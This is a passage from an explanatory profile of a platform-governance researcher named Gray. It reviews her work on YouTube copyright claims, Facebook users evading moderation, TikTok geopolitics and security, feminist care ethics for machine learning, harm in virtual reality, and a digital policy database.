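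YouTube has meanwhile made it easier for creators to use an old workaround, replacing the claimed song. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that creators outside the European Economic Area can now replace it with one of four AI-generated instrumentals. This is convenient for someone who only wanted background music, but no use to a critic whose video is about the song. If the claim was mistaken, replacing the song clears the claim but doesn't correct the mistake.

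### Getting around the rules on Facebook

Creators who dodge a copyright claim may have a fair use argument on their side. Gray's study of Facebook dealt with people whose case was usually much worse. She wrote it with Kaye and Rosalie Gillett, who had earlier worked with Suzor on gender-based violence online. Gillett, Gray and Kaye (2023), in *‘Just a little hack’*, looked at how Facebook users discuss ways around content moderation, and at how they justify it. (Some catalogues date the article 2024.)

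The researchers searched YouTube and the discussion site Reddit for 113 phrases about moderation, rather than collecting posts from Facebook itself. They analysed the videos and threads they found from 2020 and 2021, partly by hand and partly by computer. Users were going to other platforms to learn how to avoid Facebook's rules, so Facebook could not have dealt with the problem entirely on its own site.

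Some of these users did not accept that Facebook had any right to govern what they posted. Others played down what they were doing, passing off hate speech as humour or describing blocked interactions with women as "just talking". The phrase in the article's title reflects the same attitude, that breaking the rule is a small technical trick that harms no one.

Gillett and colleagues conclude that punishment often fails to deter people who see nothing wrong with what they did. They recommend that Facebook put less weight on judging single posts and threatening penalties, and do more to build a culture in which users take responsibility for one another. This is plausible, but they studied why people evade the rules and did not test whether a different approach would change behaviour. People who swap tips in public are also likely to be more committed to evasion than the average user, and might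 be less responsive to such a culture.

The study's funders included ADM+S and Meta. Meta could welcome the attention to users' attitudes, since it shifts some blame away from the company. But the authors also say that Meta's policies and enforcement can fail to deter harmful behaviour, and they ask the company to change its approach.

Gray sympathizes with YouTube creators and criticizes these Facebook users, though both groups were evading a private company's rules. The rules protect different things. A creator who hides a few seconds of music may cost a record company some income, or nothing if the use was fair, whereas a man who gets around a block to contact a woman is overriding her safety for his own convenience. A better appeals process would address many of the complaints on YouTube, but it would do little about a user who understands the rule and thinks harassment is a joke.

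## What has she argued about competition, AI and regulation?

Fairer appeals would help YouTube's video makers but still leave them dependent on one company. In 2021 Gray argued that American officials were so preoccupied with China that they overlooked TikTok's value as a possible competitor. Most of her other work on technology policy is co-written, and it covers the ethics of machine learning, harm in virtual reality, and how governments regulate digital technology.

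### TikTok as a competitor

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, began in China. Between April and August 2020, the Trump administration went from warning Americans about the app to ordering its sale. Gray's *The geopolitics of ‘platforms’* (2021) analysed what governments and companies said about TikTok in those months. She found 27 documents by keyword searches of government websites. Nineteen were American, including eight transcripts of Trump's remarks and three executive orders, and eight were English transcripts of Chinese foreign ministry press conferences. She also used a television interview with the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, fourteen statements by TikTok executives, and one by Microsoft, which was then negotiating to buy the app.

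She interpreted these documents using classical geopolitics, the theory that a country's geography shapes its foreign policy. The United States is far from any rival power and has long used alliances to stop one from dominating Europe or Asia. Gray thought its treatment of TikTok fitted this pattern. On 5 August 2020, the State Department expanded a programme to keep Chinese apps, cloud services and telecoms companies out of American networks, and Pompeo urged allies to join. The next day, Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, to take effect in 45 days unless it sold TikTok. China responded with export rules that could prevent ByteDance from including TikTok's recommendation software in a sale.

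Gray argues that this contest hid the value of TikTok as a competitor. A few American companies controlled most of the social media market, and TikTok was the first platform from outside the United States to seriously challenge them. By 2021 it had an estimated 700 million monthly users, which showed that people would adopt a new platform wherever it came from. She expected more innovation and less concentrated private power if the older companies had to compete harder for users.

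She also pointed out that TikTok had offered to let lawmakers and experts inspect the source code of its algorithms, which most platforms in the American market did not do. She took this as a sign that platforms can become more open when pressed. But the pressure came from a government threatening to ban the app, so the example is better evidence that regulation makes platforms more open than that competition does.

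Gray's evidence that officials neglected competition is stronger than her explanation of why they neglected it. The documents show how officials justified their policy, which may differ from their reasons for adopting it. Her theory is also hard to test, because almost any tough measure against a Chinese company would fit it. She acknowledges other possible motives, including Trump's personal grievances, his wish for the government to profit from a sale, and the protection of American industry.

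Gray didn't think tolerating TikTok would be enough to open up the market. She wanted governments to break up some of the largest companies and restrict their acquisitions of other firms. She also wanted common technical standards that would let people move their data to another service or communicate with people on other services. These proposals go further than her guidelines for copyright enforcement, which would leave the companies intact. She suggested public investment in new platforms on the scale of high-speed rail or national broadband, so that countries other than the United States and China could compete. This was more a research agenda than a worked-out policy, and she didn't explain how a publicly supported platform would attract users.

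In a shorter version for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, she called the main obstacle "digital nationalism". She thought that governments would have to cooperate to regulate large technology companies, which operate across borders, but that each was tempted to protect its own industry.

A later court case complicates her argument. In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, largely because he counted TikTok and YouTube among Meta's competitors. The ruling supports Gray's description of TikTok as serious competition. It also suggests that a successful rival can make the older companies harder to break up, and breaking them up was another of her aims.

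### The national security case

American officials mainly feared that the Chinese government would obtain TikTok users' data and influence what those users saw. Trump warned in his order that China could track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spy on companies. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, said that TikTok routinely removed accounts critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

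Gray answered that TikTok's data practices resembled those of American platforms. The CIA had reportedly concluded that Chinese interception of TikTok data was possible, but had found no evidence of it. TikTok reported no requests for user data from the Chinese government between July 2019 and December 2020, and it left Hong Kong after China imposed a new security law there. TikTok had removed videos about Tibetan independence and the treatment of Uighurs under its early moderation rules, but had since changed its approach. A 2020 study found that the Chinese government promoted patriotism on Douyin, ByteDance's app for China, but found no sign of this on TikTok.

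Much of this evidence concerns what TikTok was known to have done, whereas the security case rests on what China could make ByteDance do. Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and a company's privacy policy offers little protection against that. Covert access would not appear in a transparency report either. Gray recognised that the Chinese state might compel employees to help it, but called the threat theoretical. Her conclusion that TikTok was no more dangerous to its users than other platforms is fairly convincing for 2020, but less convincing as an answer to a government that wants to prevent a hostile state from gaining access.

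Some later evidence went against TikTok. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees, including some in China, had obtained journalists' user data while trying to find the source of leaks. The incident shows that staff could misuse the data despite the company's assurances, which Gray had reported with some caution. The company was acting to protect itself, and the incident doesn't show that the Chinese government was involved.

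In *Governing Chinese technologies*, Bernot, Cooney-O'Donoghue and Mann (2024) compared the responses of Australia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. All four had banned TikTok from government devices by April 2023. Such a ban reduces the risk of spying on officials while leaving the app available to everyone else, so it restricts competition much less than a general ban. Bernot and colleagues agree with Gray that security concerns can mask economic interests, though they take seriously the possibility that China could access data. They favour the EU's approach, which relies more on rules to protect citizens and their data than on attacking particular foreign companies.

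The United States went further in April 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, accepting that the government could act to stop a foreign adversary from collecting the data of tens of millions of Americans. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a deal.

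In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of data security and content moderation for TikTok's American app to a new joint venture. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture, and Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15%. The competitor that Gray valued still operates in the United States, with a recommendation algorithm licensed from ByteDance, but one of its main American owners is now Oracle, a large US technology company.

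### An ethics of care for machine learning

More competition would not necessarily make technology fairer to the people it affects, since rival companies can build on the same biased data. Later in 2021, Gray addressed how people build machine learning systems (software that learns patterns from data) in *A feminist data ethics of care for machine learning*. She co-wrote the paper with Alice Witt, a legal scholar who had studied how Instagram moderates images of women's bodies.

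The ethics of care is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and people's dependence on one another. It grew out of a dispute in psychology over the six stages of moral development that Lawrence Kohlberg proposed after following 84 boys for 20 years. Women tended to score at the third stage, where being good means helping and pleasing others. As *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* recounts, Kohlberg's former colleague Carol Gilligan objected that a theory built on boys could not be said to describe everyone. Care ethicists later questioned the idea that people are detached individuals who apply impartial rules. *Regulating AI in Mental Health* emphasises two consequences, that decisions depend on their context and that vulnerable people may need special care.

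Gray and Witt thought that vague definitions of AI ethics allowed organisations to avoid responsibility, and that this reinforced unequal power between men and women. They proposed five principles, which Cotton and Tatar (2023), in *Caring Trouble and Musical AI*, summarise. Suppose a company is building software to detect harassment:

- Diverse people should take part, including some who have experienced harassment.
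- The developers should examine how their own backgrounds affect what they count as harassment.
- They should consider people at every stage, including the workers who read and label abusive messages.
- They should be open about how the system works and answerable for its mistakes.
- They should share the responsibility fairly, so that it doesn't fall on a single ethics officer or on the worst-paid staff.

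The last principle also covers who should act. Gray returned to it in a 2022 Medium post that she wrote alone, *What can feminism do for AI ethics?* According to Cotton and Tatar, she argued that AI ethics would not improve much until everyone in the machine learning economy took responsibility for it. She described the field as "dominated by a heteropatriarchal class of men" and wanted the people working in it to change its culture radically.

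When everyone shares responsibility for a problem, each person can leave it to somebody else. The principle of accountability could prevent this if a company names who must answer for each decision. Care ethics is also hard to apply to software, because its central examples are relationships such as that between a parent and a child, and developers never meet most of the people their software affects. Including some of those people in the work helps, but a few participants can't speak for millions of users.

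Cotton and Tatar tried the principles on *Holly+*, a tool that turns uploaded audio into singing that sounds like the musician Holly Herndon. A group of token holders oversees the officially approved works made with it. They found that getting a token could depend on money, technical knowledge, personal connections or Herndon's own judgement, so they doubted that the project shared power fairly. They gave Herndon credit for explaining her own position. The principles helped them ask useful questions, but as outsiders they could not answer several of them, including who held the tokens and how the designers had considered people when collecting the data.

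There is little evidence on how well such principles work during development. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) cite Gray and Witt's article as conceptual work and say that few published studies examine the problems of putting feminist approaches to AI into practice. This is more a limitation of the whole field than an objection to the article.

Gao and colleagues' own project shows some of the problems. They held workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news reports about violence against women. Annotation companies often give this kind of work to anonymous, badly paid workers, who get little context and no say in the categories. The workshops let people discuss what the reports meant, but the group still needed labels that could go into a shared dataset. Gao and colleagues found that they had to limit how much context they considered and settle for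 what they call "tactical consensus". They also wanted to pay people without making the relationship purely transactional. The workshops tested principles related to, but not the same as, Gray and Witt's five, and on a far smaller scale than a large AI company would need.

### Harm in virtual reality

*Governing Social Virtual Reality*, which Gray wrote with Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston, extends her interest in platform rules to a newer technology that lets people wearing headsets meet as avatars in a shared three-dimensional space. The publisher says the book combines theory with practical examples and examines harm from content and conduct.

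The distinction matters because most content moderation deals with things people post. A moderator can delete racist images from the walls of a virtual room, but if someone corners another person's avatar and gropes it, there may be nothing to delete and no record of what happened. A company could record everyone all the time, but that would seriously intrude on their privacy.

The book's subtitle lists design alongside content and conduct, and design can sometimes prevent an act that moderators would struggle to judge afterwards. In 2022, for instance, Meta introduced a boundary that kept avatars in its virtual worlds about four feet apart. The boundary doesn't depend on persuading a harasser that he is wrong, which was the difficulty in Gray's Facebook study. However, it doesn't stop verbal abuse, and someone still has to decide how much freedom of movement other users should lose.

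### A database of digital regulation

Gray's TikTok article called for governments to cooperate on regulation, which requires knowing each other's policies. The International Digital Policy Observatory is a free online database intended to help. When the observatory launched, the University of Sydney's *Fake news and misinformation* (2024) said it would track policies from 50 countries on misinformation, AI regulation, online harm, cybersecurity and digital identity.

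The database collects bills, laws, regulations and other policy documents. It also includes news, academic research, podcasts and videos on the same topics, so someone reading about a proposed AI law can also find commentary on it. Software collects some of this material, and specialists choose the search terms and refine the results. Users can explore the database through timelines and maps of related terms.

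Gray and Terry Flew lead the International Digital Policy Observatory, according to the University of Sydney's project page, although the launch announcement and annual report name only Flew. Researchers at the University of New South Wales and the University of Technology Sydney also take part. The project has a 2023 research infrastructure grant from the Australian Research Council, and one of its main partners is the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies. The partnership could help the researchers reach industry, but it also gives them a reason to explain how they choose material on contested rules.

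By December 2024, the International Digital Policy Observatory had opened only two of its five collections, those on misinformation and AI regulation, according to its *IDPO Report 2024*. The other three were due in 2025, when the team also needed to find new funding. The site had received just over 5,000 visits since April. That is modest for a public website, though a few visits from people drafting legislation could matter more than thousands from casual readers.

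The university called it the world's first comprehensive, open-source and free database of its kind. That claim depends heavily on the word "comprehensive", since the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had run a public observatory of AI policy since 2020. The Sydney project has the advantage of covering AI alongside other digital rules, because a law on online content may affect an AI chatbot even if the legislators were thinking about social media.

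### Submissions to government

Gray has also co-signed several submissions to Australian inquiries. They are evidence of positions she was willing to support, but not of which ideas were hers.

*Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, by Flew, Chesher and colleagues, was a response to a government discussion paper in August 2023. Gray was one of the ten authors, who came from media studies and political science. In the abstract, they welcome the chance to consider the public good early and to design suitable regulation, particularly for generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, but they propose no specific rules. The government later considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its national plan, published in December 2025, relied mainly on existing laws.

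The International Digital Policy Observatory lists two more submissions from 2024. Gray, Flew and the policy specialist Rob Nicholls wrote one to Australia's competition regulator about the final report of its inquiry into digital platform services. The three and five co-authors wrote the other to a parliamentary committee on social media and Australian society. The committee's subjects included age checks, recommendation algorithms, and Meta's decision to stop paying Australian news publishers.

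### Her own statements on AI

Besides the 2022 post, Gray took part in a half-hour public conversation at the University of Sydney called "Policy and Governance Challenges of AI". The event programme describes her as an expert on platform policy but does not summarise what she planned to say.

There is no known statement by Gray alone on whether companies should be free to train generative AI on copyrighted work, or on the risk that advanced AI could escape human control. Her earlier research does not show which side she would take on copyright, because she was wary of both Google and the media companies that opposed it.
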